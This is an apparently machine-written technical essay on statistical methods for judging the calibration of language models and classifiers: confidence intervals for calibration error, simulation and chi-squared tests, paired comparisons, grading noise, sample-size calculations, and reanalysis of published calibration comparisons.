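Sun and colleagues adjust the lower limit if it falls below $T^+/2$, because an estimate that cannot go below zero has only one tail. They first compute the one-sided limit, $T^+ - 1.28\,\hat\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$. If this is also below $T^+/2$, they use it as the lower limit, or use 0 if it is negative. Otherwise, they set the lower limit to $T^+/2$.

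A separate rule decides whether zero itself belongs in the interval. It does if the estimate is small enough to be unremarkable for a calibrated model:

$$T^+ < 1.28\,\frac{\sigma_0}{n\sqrt{w}}$$

Taking square roots of the limits gives an interval for the calibration error on the scale of probabilities.

In the worked example, $T$ is −0.0043, so $T^+$ is 0. The bins are 0.1 wide and the confidences range from 0.5 to 1, which gives a threshold of 0.0074. $T$ is below this threshold, so the interval includes zero. The upper limit is 0.0108, and after taking square roots the interval runs from 0 to 0.10. The 100 answers are therefore compatible with both perfect calibration and a typical error of ten percentage points. The square root of the threshold is 0.086, so even an estimated error of eight percentage points would not rule out perfect calibration with this test.

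In the simulations, these intervals covered the true value about as often as they should, even with 100 answers, and were shorter than those from subsampling and the HulC. One weakness in small samples is that the interval would shrink to the single value 0 if every bin's accuracy happened to match its confidence exactly, because $\hat\sigma_1$ would then be 0.

The theory also assumes that confidences spread over the whole possible range and that the expected number of answers in every bin grows with the sample. These assumptions may not hold for language models. Stated confidences that cluster at 90, 95 and 100, for example, violate them. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of bins, their method did well in all but one case, where the bins were 0.1 wide and the simulated confidences were concentrated near 1.

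The gap must also change gradually with confidence, and the bins must narrow fast enough as the sample grows. If the change in the gap is at most proportional to the change in confidence, the number of bins must grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ but slower than $n$. If the bins are too wide, the interval covers the binned error instead of the true one. Finally, the test questions must be new to the model. Sun and colleagues found that the estimated error of an image classifier shrank towards zero as they mixed more of its training images into the test set.

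The choice of confidence interval can change the conclusion about a real model's calibration. Sun and colleagues examined a system that combines several machine-learning models to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls using brain scans and demographic data. Its estimated calibration error was 4.52%.

| Method | Interval for calibration error |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 2.97% to 11.30% |
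| Sun and colleagues | 0 to 8.27% |

Only the bootstrap interval suggests that the system is miscalibrated. The estimate lies 1.6 points above the bottom of that interval and 6.8 points below the top, as expected if resampling had pushed the results upward. Sun and colleagues take their own interval to suggest that the system is calibrated. That reading is too generous, because the data do not exclude an error of 8%, which would matter to a doctor.

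### Testing for perfect calibration by simulation

An evaluator who only wants to know whether chance could explain an ECE can simulate a calibrated model directly. The procedure is:

1. Keep the model's confidences as they are.
2. Draw a new outcome for each answer, so that an answer with confidence 0.8 is right with probability 0.8.
3. Compute the ECE of the simulated outcomes, with the same bins.
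4. Repeat many times and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as high as the observed one.

If $k$ of $N$ simulated ECEs are at least as high as the observed ECE, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. The simulation draws new outcomes from the stated confidences instead of the observed accuracies, so, unlike the bootstrap, it doesn't treat chance gaps between the two as real.

The worked example is small enough to calculate exactly. A perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of 0.06 or more in about 69% of tests, so the observed 0.06 is consistent with perfect calibration. Rejecting perfect calibration at the 5% level would require an ECE of at least 0.12.

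*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant from weather forecasting called consistency resampling, which resamples the confidences with replacement before drawing the outcomes. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares this with the variant that keeps the confidences fixed. With fixed confidences, the false-positive rate is exact. If the model is calibrated, the observed outcomes arise in the same way as the simulated ones, so the observed result is equally likely to take any rank among them. With 19 simulations, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest. Consistency resampling has no such guarantee, but its false-positive rate also stayed close to 5% in the *T-Cal* experiments.

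The evaluator can use any measure of miscalibration in the test, but some detect miscalibration more often than others. Lee and colleagues simulated models that alternated rapidly between overconfidence and underconfidence. With the same number of bins, the debiased squared error detected miscalibration most often, followed by the plug-in squared error and then binned absolute error. They also constructed a case in which the plug-in squared error is lower on average for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one. The miscalibrated model is underconfident, so its outcomes vary less than its confidences imply. The reduced noise lowers the plug-in squared error by more than the real gaps between confidence and accuracy raise it.

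T-Cal applies the debiased estimate with 2, 4, 8, 16 and more bins, and rejects perfect calibration if any of the results is too high. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, it divides the 5% equally among the bin counts. For models that use only a few confidence values, Lee and colleagues run an exact binomial test at each value and divide the 5% among the values. This suits stated confidences, but a single wrong answer at a stated confidence of 100% is enough to reject calibration, because a calibrated model is never wrong at that confidence.

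Lee and colleagues do not expect any model trained on finite data to be perfectly calibrated, so with enough questions a good test of perfect calibration will reject almost every model, even those with errors too small to matter. They extend T-Cal to test whether the error exceeds a small allowance. Failing to reject a model doesn't show that it is calibrated, especially with only 100 answers.

### Tests with a ready-made formula

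The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which medical statisticians have used since 1980, needs no simulation. It compares the number of right answers in each bin, $O_b$, with the number expected from the confidences, $E_b = n_b\bar c_b$:

$$\sum_b \frac{(O_b - E_b)^2}{n_b\,\bar c_b(1-\bar c_b)}$$

The test divides each squared difference by the difference's variance under perfect calibration, so a shortfall of two answers counts for more at high confidence, where outcomes should vary less. In the worked example, two bins each fell short by two answers. The one at 0.65 confidence contributes 0.88, and the one at 0.85 contributes 1.57. The total across all bins is 2.92.

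The evaluator compares this total with a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of variables in the sum is called the degrees of freedom. For a model tested on new questions, it equals the number of bins. Sun and colleagues subtract two from the number of bins, which applies when the confidences come from a logistic regression fitted to the same data. With five bins, five degrees of freedom give a p-value of 0.71, close to the simulation's 0.69, while subtracting two would give 0.40. As with the formula for null ECE, simulation is safer when a bin has very few expected wrong answers.

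Vennos, Xing and Franck (2026), in *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions*, avoid bins by fitting a recalibration curve. For right and wrong answers, the curve is a straight line on the scale of log odds:

$$\log\frac{g}{1-g} = \log\delta + \gamma\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the original confidence and $g$ the recalibrated one. If $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the curve leaves the confidences unchanged. The test subtracts the log-likelihood of the outcomes under the original confidences from their log-likelihood under the fitted curve, and compares twice the difference with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

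Such a test fits only two parameters, so it should be good at detecting general overconfidence in a small sample. It can miss errors that a straight line cannot fit, and a similar test failed to detect the rapidly alternating errors in the simulations by Lee and colleagues. The evaluator also has to adjust any confidence of exactly 0 or 1 slightly before fitting, because its log odds are infinite.

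### Comparing two models

Testing each model separately doesn't show which is better calibrated, because a pass can mean a smaller real error or just noisier data. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that the model with the lower ECE may be the one that the test rejects. Lee and colleagues report such a case for two image classifiers, both recalibrated with isotonic regression. ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.62% and failed the test, while VGG-19 had an ECE of 1.13% and passed.

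Checking whether two intervals overlap is also unreliable. Suppose two estimates have the same standard error $s$ and come from separate sets of questions. Their 95% intervals overlap until the estimates are $3.92s$ apart, but a difference of $2.77s$ is significant at the 5% level. If both models answer the same questions and the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, a difference of $1.96s$ is enough. When valid intervals for two such models don't overlap, as in one comparison by Sun and colleagues, it is usually safe to conclude that the models differ, but an overlap doesn't settle whether they do.

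A paired analysis compares two models on the same questions. For a score averaged over questions, such as accuracy or the Brier score, the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the mean difference and its standard error. This largely cancels out the effect of questions that are hard for both models. But a difference in Brier scores may have little to do with calibration.

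For calibration error, Sun and colleagues' variance formula suggests a similar approach when both models are clearly miscalibrated. Their $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of the following quantity, which has one value for each answer:

$$q_i = 2\,g(c_i)(y_i - c_i) - g(c_i)^2$$

An evaluator can estimate $g$ from the bins, calculate $q_i$ for both models, and use the differences on each question to get a standard error for the difference in squared calibration error. If either model is close to calibrated, its $q_i$ are close to 0 and the standard error is too small.

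Most evaluators who want a paired comparison use a paired bootstrap instead. They resample the questions, keeping both models' answers to each question together, and recompute the difference for each resample. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested this method on simulated differences in average scores. In a setting designed to give 80% power, the paired bootstrap and two similar tests detected the difference in a median of 79% of cases.

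Even for averages, the bootstrap can go wrong when two systems disagree on only a few questions, as often happens when an evaluator compares two prompts or two versions of one model. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, recommends the exact McNemar test for such cases. This test uses only the questions that exactly one system got right. Suppose there are five such questions and the same system got all five right. The exact two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$. A bootstrap sample shows no advantage only if it leaves out all five questions, which has a probability of about 0.7%. Doubling this gives a two-sided bootstrap p-value of about 0.01.

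There seems to be no published proof or simulation showing that a paired bootstrap gives valid intervals for differences in ECE, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Resampling adds a second layer of noise, which cancels only if it is equally large for both models. On 1,000 questions with ten equal-mass bins, perfectly calibrated models with accuracies of 60% and 95% have null ECEs of 0.039 and 0.017, so the observed difference averages 0.022 although the true difference is 0. The difference averages 0.031 in the bootstrap samples. A 95% interval around that average would usually exclude zero, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the more accurate model is better calibrated.

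A paired bootstrap of the debiased squared error has a smaller shift, but the shift still doesn't cancel when the two models have different amounts of noise. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), which compares successive checkpoints of a model, uses a version in which every bootstrap sample has as many right and as many wrong answers from each checkpoint as the original data. Holding accuracy fixed in this way would leave out part of the sampling error for ECE, which depends directly on accuracy.

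An evaluator who needs a paired bootstrap for ECE can check it by simulation. The evaluator fits a curve of accuracy against confidence for each model, treats the two curves as the truth, and draws new outcomes from them. The simulated outcomes should agree between the two models about as often as the real ones do. The evaluator then runs the bootstrap on each simulated dataset, and the share of intervals that contain the known difference in ECE estimates the method's coverage for that comparison.

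### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level rejects a true hypothesis 5% of the time. Across 20 independent tests of true hypotheses, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. Comparing every pair among ten models takes 45 tests, and if all ten were equally well calibrated, about two tests would still be significant on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 45 comparisons would need a p-value below 0.0011.

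Trying several bin counts, confidence measures or question subsets and reporting the most striking result has the same effect, even if only one test appears in the paper. The correction has to cover every analysis the evaluator could have reported. It isn't necessary when the evaluator makes no claim about any single test. Matsubara and colleagues therefore leave it out of TCE, which is just the percentage of tests that reject.

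### Related questions, repeated answers and different seeds

All of these methods assume independent answers. If a benchmark asks five questions about each passage, their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, and all five answers fall in the same bin, the variance of the bin's accuracy is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$ times what it would be with independent answers. A thousand such questions estimate the bin's accuracy about as precisely as 455 independent ones.

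Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this case, which treat each passage as one unit. A bootstrap should likewise draw whole passages with all their questions, although this doesn't remove the second layer of noise. The simulation test understates the noise and rejects too often if it draws each outcome independently. To avoid this, the evaluator has to estimate the correlation between outcomes within a passage, which can't be determined from the confidences alone, and build it into the simulated outcomes.

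Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. If a model answers each of 100 questions ten times, a bootstrap should draw questions and keep all ten answers to each, because the 1,000 answers are not independent. Drawing new answers while keeping the questions fixed shows only how much the result would change if the same benchmark were run again. When confidence is calculated from agreement among sampled answers, it must vary in the bootstrap too, because it is also an estimate. If the true agreement rate is 0.8, an estimate from ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.13.

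The random seed matters when a claim is about a training method rather than one trained model. Two training runs of the same method can differ in calibration, and a larger test set does not average out this difference. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) pairs the runs of two methods, counts how often the first method wins, and resamples the pairs to get an interval. For calibration, a win would be a lower estimated error. But if every run uses the same test questions, an unusual set of questions affects all of them, so the evaluator should resample questions as well as runs.

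### Wrong grades

Sampling error shrinks as the number of questions grows. Errors in grading don't. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, analyse the case where a grader marks a wrong answer right with probability $a$ and a right answer right with probability $b$. At confidence $C$, the share of answers marked right is then

$$a + (b-a)\,\Pr(Y=1 \mid C)$$

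Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but the grader marks only $0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.90 = 86\%$ of them right, so the model looks overconfident by four points. With 100,000 questions, the confidence interval for this gap would be narrow and exclude zero. Grading errors can also hide miscalibration. If the model were right on 94% of those answers, the grader would mark about 90% right, and an underconfident model would look calibrated.

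Hanada and Futami show that averaging several graders or taking a majority vote doesn't generally remove the bias caused by grading errors. If the error rates are known, the evaluator can replace each mark (1 for "right", 0 for "wrong") with $(\text{mark} - a)/(b - a)$, where $a$ is the probability that a wrong answer is marked right and $b$ is the probability that a right answer is marked right. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.95$, "right" becomes 1.056 and "wrong" becomes −0.056, and the average corrected mark at each confidence level equals the true accuracy in expectation. The corrected marks vary more than true labels would, so the estimate is noisier.

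The correction assumes that grading errors don't depend on the model's confidence once the true label is known. A language model acting as grader could break this assumption if confident wording makes it more likely to mark an answer correct. When the error rates are unknown, Hanada and Futami's method can estimate them from two graders' marks without any true labels, provided the graders make mistakes independently. Two language models may well share mistakes, so regrading a random sample by hand is safer. The sample gives only estimates of $a$ and $b$, so the interval must also account for their uncertainty. A bootstrap can do this by resampling the regraded answers each time and recalculating both rates.

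## How many test questions a calibration claim needs

Calibration data can support four different claims:

- The model is overconfident or underconfident on average.
- The model is miscalibrated at some level of confidence.
- The model's calibration error is below a stated limit.
- Model A is better calibrated than model B.

The number of questions needed depends on the claim, and an evaluator can estimate it in advance with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. The calculations below use the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, and assume independent questions unless stated otherwise.

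### Overconfidence on average

An evaluator can test for average overconfidence without bins. The average of $c_i - y_i$ over all answers is the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. It is an ordinary average, so the ordinary standard error applies. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer about the same confidence, the variance of $c_i - y_i$ is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. To detect a gap of two percentage points, the evaluator needs

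$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.16}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}100 \text{ questions}$$

A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is 0.84 standard errors larger than that, 80% of tests will reach significance. The required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of one point takes about 12,600 questions.

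When confidence varies between answers, the variance of the per-question gap between confidence and correctness equals the Brier score minus the square of the average gap. The worked example had a Brier score of 0.1815 and an average gap of 0.02, so detecting that gap would take about 3,600 questions, not 100. Detecting the same gap takes fewer questions when the model is more accurate. At 95% accuracy and constant confidence, it takes about 930.

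Asking each question several times also helps, but only up to a point. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Four answers to each question halve the variance of the accuracy estimate, but even unlimited answers remove only two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. The same limit applies to the average gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is constant.

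A test can need many more questions when those questions are related. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages made the standard error of the score 3.05 times as large. A similar increase in the standard error of the calibration gap would multiply the number of questions needed by about nine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A power calculation based on such standard errors would give only about a sixth to a third of the number of questions needed.

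### Comparing two models' average gaps

If two models answer separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference between their gaps is the sum of the two variances. Detecting a two-point difference when both models are 80% accurate takes about 6,300 questions per model, twice as many as detecting a two-point gap in one model.

Giving both models the same questions can reduce this number. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two models' values of $c_i - y_i$. With a variance of 0.16 for each model and a difference of $\delta$ to detect, the evaluator needs

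$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 2 \times 0.16 \times (1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, a two-point difference takes about 3,100 shared questions. With a correlation of 0.2, it takes about 5,000.

Pairing may help less with calibration than with accuracy. Two models' accuracies are correlated because both tend to fail on hard questions. If both also lower their confidence on those questions, $c_i - y_i$ already accounts for the difficulty, so it is less correlated between the models. An evaluator should therefore estimate $\rho$ from a pilot test instead of taking it from an accuracy comparison.

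Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new evaluations, based on a calculation that 969 can detect a three-point difference in score. Correcting an arithmetic slip lowers that result to 727, because the variance of the difference should be 1/12 instead of 1/9 at the stated correlation of 0.5. But the example assumes that each score is an exact probability. With right-or-wrong grades, 80% accuracy and the same correlation, detecting a three-point difference takes about 1,400 questions.

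A claim that one model is better calibrated than another has to compare the sizes of their errors, not just the difference between their average gaps. If one model is overconfident by two points and the other is underconfident by two points, their average gaps differ by four points, but the errors are equally large. For two clearly miscalibrated models whose error is about the same size at every confidence level, Sun and colleagues' variance formula gives roughly the same sample sizes for a difference in RMS calibration error as for a difference in average gap. This approximation fails when calibration is nearly perfect.

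Large differences take far fewer questions to detect. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compares three base language models with their instruct versions, which are further trained to follow instructions, on three multiple-choice tests. For each subset size, it draws 1,000 random subsets of questions and computes both models' ECE on each, using ten equal-width bins. It then finds the smallest size at which the base model has the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of subsets. In eight of the nine comparisons, this took between 48 and 197 questions on average. The ninth, Ministral-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, took 750.

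These numbers are too low for a significance test. If 97.5% of subsets show the difference in the right direction, the true difference is about 1.96 standard errors, and a test at the 5% level would detect it only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many questions. The figure of 750 is probably also too low because subsets that large overlapped heavily, as in the WinoBias experiment.

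### Miscalibration at an unknown level of confidence

An average gap of zero can hide errors that cancel, so an evaluator looking for miscalibration at any confidence level has to examine each part of the confidence range, which usually takes more data.

Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often two measures fail to detect miscalibration when the false-alarm rate is 5%. One was the usual binned error with equal-width bins, and the other was their own monotonic sweep with equal-mass bins. Both measures needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 answers, they reliably detected only errors above 10%. The sweep missed significantly fewer errors than binned error did, especially below 10,000 answers.

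The simulation used RMS calibration error and spread confidences evenly from 0 to 1. The probability of being right at confidence $c$ was $c^d$, and Roelofs and colleagues varied $d$ to produce different amounts of error. An error of 10% corresponds to $d$ of about 1.45, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 72% of the time, and answers given with 50% confidence are right 37% of the time.

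Such a model is overconfident at every level between 0 and 1, or underconfident at every level if $d$ is below 1, so the average gap is almost as large as the RMS error. An overconfident model with an RMS error of 2% has an average gap of 1.8 points, which the test without bins would detect with about 3,900 answers. The figure of 10,000 therefore depends on the measures used as well as the size of the error. It is also a poor guide to language models that state only a few high confidences, because their answers are distributed very differently.

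### How the number grows with bins and precision

Kumar and colleagues proved how many answers are enough to estimate squared calibration error to within 50% of its true value. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the results for $B$ bins are

$$\text{plug-in: } \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{debiased: } \frac{\sqrt{B}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the RMS calibration error of the binned model. In both formulas, halving the error quadruples the number of answers needed. Going from 10 to 40 bins quadruples the plug-in requirement but only doubles the debiased requirement.

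The plug-in estimate needs more answers because its upward bias, about $Bp(1-p)/n$, grows in proportion to the number of bins, $B$. With ten bins, 80% accuracy and a true error of 0.05, just reducing this bias to half the true squared error takes 1,280 answers. After debiasing, the remaining noise partly cancels across bins, so its total grows only with $\sqrt{B}$.

The results are rates, so an evaluator cannot use them alone to choose a number of questions. They require every bin to hold at least half its equal share of the population. Stated confidences often break this condition because models use some values very rarely. The same paper's abstract also gives $B/\varepsilon^2$ for a different task, recalibrating a model by replacing its confidences with bin averages, where $\varepsilon$ is the error left after recalibration.

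Kipnis gives a formula with constants for testing calibration in many bins. The test's signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

$$u = \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2B}}$$

and the combined risk of a false alarm and a missed detection is $2\Phi(-u/2)$. A ratio of 2 gives a combined risk of 32%, and a ratio of 4 gives 5%. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and 80% power, the ratio must be at least $1.64 + 0.84 \approx 2.49$.

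This $\varepsilon$ is not the gap between confidence and accuracy but the error Kipnis defines for models that predict whole distributions. For right-or-wrong answers in equal-mass bins, the variance of the debiased estimate leads to a similar formula:

$$u = \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{p(1-p)\sqrt{2B}}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is again the binned RMS error. By this formula, detecting an error of 0.02 with ten bins and 80% accuracy takes about 4,400 answers. Putting the same 0.02 into Kipnis's original formula would give about 27,800.

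Even 4,400 questions is too few, because the normal approximation behind the formula works best with many bins and omits some of the scatter in a miscalibrated model's results. The chi-squared distribution used in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test gives about 6,500. This is roughly twice the 3,100 needed to detect an average gap of the same size, because the calculation includes chance deviations in ten bins instead of one overall average.

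If finer patterns of miscalibration matter, the number of bins should grow with the sample. When accuracy changes gradually with confidence, the test by Lee and colleagues uses a number of bins proportional to $n^{2/5}$. Under the $\sqrt{B}/\varepsilon^2$ rate, detecting an error one-tenth the size then takes about 316 times as many answers. With a fixed number of bins, it takes 100 times as many, but errors that cancel within a bin remain undetected.

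### Showing that the error is below a limit

To claim that a model's error is below a limit, an evaluator has to reject the hypothesis that the error is at or above it. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. For the average gap, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the limits, such as −0.02 to 0.02. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests for changes in model behaviour, fixes its equivalence limits in advance so that the results cannot influence them.

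The number of questions needed depends on how far the model's true average gap is from the limit. At 80% accuracy, a model with a true gap of zero would need about 3,400 questions to have an 80% chance of passing a two-point limit. A model with a true gap of one point, half the limit, would need about 9,900 for the same chance.

The same reasoning applies to binned RMS error. With ten bins, it takes about 1,100 questions to show that a perfectly calibrated model has an error below 0.05, and about twice as many for a model whose true error is 0.025. This result limits only the binned error averaged over all answers, so a limit on rare high-confidence mistakes needs a separate calculation.

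### Sample-size rules from medicine

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a risk model on new patients. Their sample-size rules count "events", meaning patients who had the outcome the model predicts. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large patient dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Later versions of the rule set the same minimum for non-events.

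For a language model, wrong answers are usually the rarer outcome. Getting 100 to 200 of them takes 500 to 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy and 2,000 to 4,000 at 95% accuracy.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, argue that such rules are only a starting point because they ignore how the predictions are distributed. They propose choosing an acceptable confidence-interval width for each performance measure, calculating the sample size needed to achieve each width, and using the largest. One of these measures is the calibration slope, the $\gamma$ in the log-odds recalibration curve used by Vennos and colleagues. A slope of 1 is consistent with perfect calibration, while a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

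Their example is a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, which happened to 43% of patients. Estimating the ratio of observed to expected events with a 95% confidence interval 0.22 wide takes 423 patients. Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide takes 949, so the slope determines the sample size.

Riley and colleagues then checked how these sample sizes would affect a calibration curve. They simulated 100 tests of each size for a perfectly calibrated model and plotted all the curves together.

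| Patients | Events | Spread of the observed curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With 100 or 200 events, a calibrated model could easily appear off by ten percentage points in part of the range. Riley and colleagues considered 949 patients a sensible compromise because more than doubling the sample narrowed the spread only slightly.

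The distribution of predictions can matter more than the number of events. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) simulated models with narrow and wide ranges of predicted risk. When the range was very narrow, the 95% interval for the calibration slope averaged more than 1 in width, even with about 500 events. If all the predictions are similar, the data contain little information about how outcomes change with them.

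This is a serious problem for language models whose stated confidences cluster together. Suppose a calibrated model states 90% confidence on half its answers and 95% on the rest. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard-error formula, which implies that an interval of width 0.3 for the slope would take about 19,700 questions, about 20 times the 949 patients in the covid-19 example. The model would answer nearly 1,500 of those questions wrong.

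For such a model, measuring the gap at each stated confidence is more efficient. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 280 answers at a stated confidence of 90% and about 150 at 95%. Evaluators of language models can therefore use the clinical method of choosing the required precision first, but not the standard measures or fixed event counts. As in clinical work, they can also simulate calibration curves, drawing outcomes from the model's own confidences to see how much the diagram varies at the planned sample size.

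All these calculations use guesses about accuracy and the distribution of confidences. The Bayesian method in the same 2026 paper replaces each guess with a range of plausible values. It can then find a sample size that reaches the required precision with, say, 90% probability, instead of only on average.

### What common test sizes can detect

The table gives the smallest effects, in percentage points, that tests of four sizes can detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level. It assumes independent questions and an accuracy of about 80% at every confidence level, which gives a variance of 0.16. The binned columns use RMS calibration error in ten equal-mass bins. The limit column gives the lowest limit that a perfectly calibrated model would pass 80% of the time. The comparisons are between two models' signed average gaps, and the paired column assumes a correlation of 0.5.

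| Questions per model | Average gap | Binned RMS error | Limit on binned RMS error | Difference in average gap, separate questions | Difference in average gap, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 2,500 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The binned figures for 100 questions are rough because each bin would hold only about two wrong answers. The binned figures are somewhat lower than the thresholds from Roelofs and colleagues at 500 and 10,000 answers, partly because the chi-squared test is a different method and partly because their "reliably" may mean more than 80% power.

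Every figure in the table falls by almost half at 95% accuracy and rises by a quarter at 50% accuracy. If related questions double the standard error, the smallest detectable effects also double, and 10,000 questions are only as informative as 2,500 independent ones.

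## Which published calibration comparisons exceed sampling noise

Many papers report calibration error without a confidence interval. Readers can still roughly check whether a result exceeds sampling noise if the paper gives the number of questions, the bins and the accuracy.

They can start by comparing the reported error with its null value, the average error of a perfectly calibrated model on the same test. An error near or below the null value is no evidence of miscalibration. To judge a gap between two models, they also need its standard error. If a model is miscalibrated by about the same amount $g$ at every level of confidence, the large-sample formula from Sun and colleagues gives its squared error a standard error of $2g\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $2g$ puts this on the scale of RMS calibration error:

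$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is also the standard error of the model's accuracy, so a published interval for accuracy can also serve as a rough interval for a large calibration error. For independent and equally precise estimates, a difference is significant if it exceeds about 2.8 standard errors, which is 2.8 percentage points for 2,500 questions at 50% accuracy and about 5 points for 400 questions at 15% accuracy. The threshold is usually lower when the models answer the same questions. This calculation is precise enough for many published comparisons, though not for close ones.

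### Recalibrated image classifiers

Roelofs and colleagues found that using the usual binned error to choose a recalibration method gave the best one for three of ten classifiers, while using their own monotonic sweep did so for seven. The candidates were temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, measured on a separate set of images.

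Ten classifiers are a small sample too. The sweep was right on seven of them. Random picking would be right on about three and would have only a 2% chance of being right on seven or more, so the sweep was probably better than guessing. The evidence that it beats the usual measure is weaker. Both measures were right on the same three classifiers and wrong on another three, including both ImageNet models. Only the sweep was right on the remaining four, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 0.125$ for that difference.

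Roelofs and colleagues estimated the true errors from fitted curves. If those curves rise with confidence, as the sweep assumes, they may also favour the sweep.

The type of bin can also affect such rankings. Roelofs and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nixon and colleagues in which equal-mass bins gave more stable rankings of recalibration methods.

Sun and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the calibration error of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The uncalibrated models had clearly higher errors than the corrected ones, but the intervals overlapped widely for the three correction methods: temperature scaling, matrix scaling (which adjusts all the class scores together with a fitted matrix) and focal loss (a training objective that gives less weight to images the model already classifies confidently). The experiment supports the claim that correction helps but not a ranking of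 the three methods, though a paired analysis might still separate them.

### Four language models on 100 questions

Sun and colleagues also tested four language models on the 100 business-ethics questions in MMLU. With 20 bins, the models had ECEs of 37.26%, 13.92%, 9.02% and 7.20%, and only the model with the highest ECE was significantly miscalibrated.

The three lower ECEs are in the range that chance alone can produce, so the four ECEs don't establish that the fourth model was about twice as well calibrated as the second. At 80% accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would average an ECE of 14% on 100 questions if its answers filled all 20 bins equally, and 7% if they filled only five. Stated confidences usually fill only a few bins.

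The test is inconclusive about whether those three models are calibrated and how they rank against each other. With 100 questions and 80% accuracy, average overconfidence must be at least 11 percentage points for an evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One of the three could be overconfident by five or even ten points and still pass.

### A gap that binning does not change

*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) is a larger, preregistered test of Laya, the decision model whose ECE rose with the number of bins in an earlier comparison. The model's mean confidence was 55.3% and its accuracy was 76.7%, so it was underconfident by 21.4 points.

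Every occupied bin showed underconfidence of 6.5 to 27.5 points. The ECE was therefore the same, 0.21423, with 10, 15 or 20 equal-width bins and with equal-mass bins.

The model gave 1,767 distinct confidence values, so the test had at least that many answers. The standard error of the average gap is therefore at most about one point, and the gap is more than 20 times that. The earlier study found a lower ECE, about 0.15 with 15 bins, on a different set of 1,065 items. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the different questions could easily explain it.

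*Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* notes that the model's documentation reads as a warning about overconfidence, so the model's underconfidence is surprising. The released settings divide its scores by temperatures between about 1.25 and 1.98, which lowers its confidences and may explain the underconfidence. According to the dataset's documentation, another system, JEV, is overconfident by 2.3 points. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small would require about 2,400 questions at 80% accuracy.

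### Close rankings on about 1,000 questions

The studies of language models by Dai and Wang and by Ghosh and colleagues contain closer comparisons. On 1,000 MMLU questions with ten bins, Dai and Wang measured an ECE of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 and 0.115 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. At 80% accuracy, the null ECE is at most about 0.032, so both models are very probably miscalibrated.

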